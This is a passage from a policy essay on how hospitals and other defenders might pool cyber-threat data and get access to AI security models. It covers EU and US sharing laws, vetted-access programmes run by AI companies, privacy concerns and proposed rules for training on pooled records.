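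Two other European laws encourage pooling. The NIS2 directive requires member states to let organisations such as hospitals exchange threat information voluntarily, under arrangements that set their own conditions. The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, funds national cyber hubs and cross-border hubs in which at least three countries take part. Its aims include helping to develop AI and data-analysis tools, which makes it the clearest official support for training among the laws described here. The members of each cross-border hub still have to settle by agreement what they may exchange.

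### Access to finished models

A hospital that can't train its own model could use a stronger one from an AI company. These companies restrict their models' most dangerous cyber abilities but have begun to vet defenders who want fuller access. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which users verify their identity before its models will help with some security work. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies and maintainers of critical software through a narrower programme, Project Glasswing.

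Both approaches leave out some defenders. Choosing organisations by name favours those the AI company already knows, which rarely include small hospitals. Identity checks make access available to more people but confirm only who a user is, so an intruder who takes over a verified analyst's account gets the analyst's permissions. The company can monitor for suspicious use, but it then also sees the incident details that honest users type in. A hospital that joined to avoid the risks of a shared pool would instead be giving those details to one large operator.

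Governments and non-profit organisations have started to widen access. The June 2026 order directed agencies to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools, including the strongest models where appropriate, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). In September the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI exploring how AI could help state and local governments defend themselves. The pilot involves the sharing centre that serves those governments, so it may be an early test of how a sharing scheme and an AI company divide rights over members' data.

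Refusals are the most likely source of complaints. A company that tightens its safeguards will refuse some requests from genuine defenders, and one that withdraws a model or a user's access can interrupt an investigation. A sharing scheme that depends on an outside model should keep a backup that it can run itself. The hospitals could use a small open model, even if its analysis were much poorer.

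### Freer sharing and its critics

The 35 business groups argue that AI has greatly shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. They say defenders must therefore share faster, and that speed "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides". The signatories of the August 2026 open letter also wanted better sharing. The first part of the groups' argument is sound, as the rush to fix PHP showed. The evidence that speed depends on legal certainty is weaker, since Daniel saw little change while that certainty was missing. The groups' members would also benefit from protection against lawsuits whether or not sharing became faster.

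Privacy was the main objection when Congress debated the Act. The Congressional Research Service reports that recent inspectors' reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the Act. Those reviews covered indicators, most of which contain little personal information. Their findings would not apply to a pool of full logs and incident reports, and permission to share more kinds of data would need stronger privacy rules than the Act has now.

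Trust is harder to create by law. In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security created a council, ANCHOR-CI, for discussions with critical industries. It replaced an older council that had protected participants from some legal risks, but its charter does not include that protection. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, the health sector's sharing centre, objected in *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* that companies had relied on the protection to speak candidly about their weaknesses. His complaint is self-interested, but it matches the FBI's and the Justice Department's accounts of why firms withhold information.

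Congress could also make sharing compulsory. A 2022 law already requires some organisations to report serious incidents and ransom payments, and the Congressional Research Service raises the possibility of requiring security companies, cloud providers or hospitals to share indicators as well. Compulsion would fill some of the gaps that exist in every data pool because organisations are afraid to share. It would also remove contributors' simplest protection against an operator they do not trust, which is to stop sending data.

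Daniel suggested renewing the Act unchanged for a few years while Congress updates it for AI. He wanted new definitions for threats such as distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. The same update could include a rule on training. It might require an operator to tell contributors before it trains on their records, to name who will receive the model, and to say what happens to the model when a contributor leaves. The ten hospitals could write all three requirements into their own agreement without waiting for Congress.
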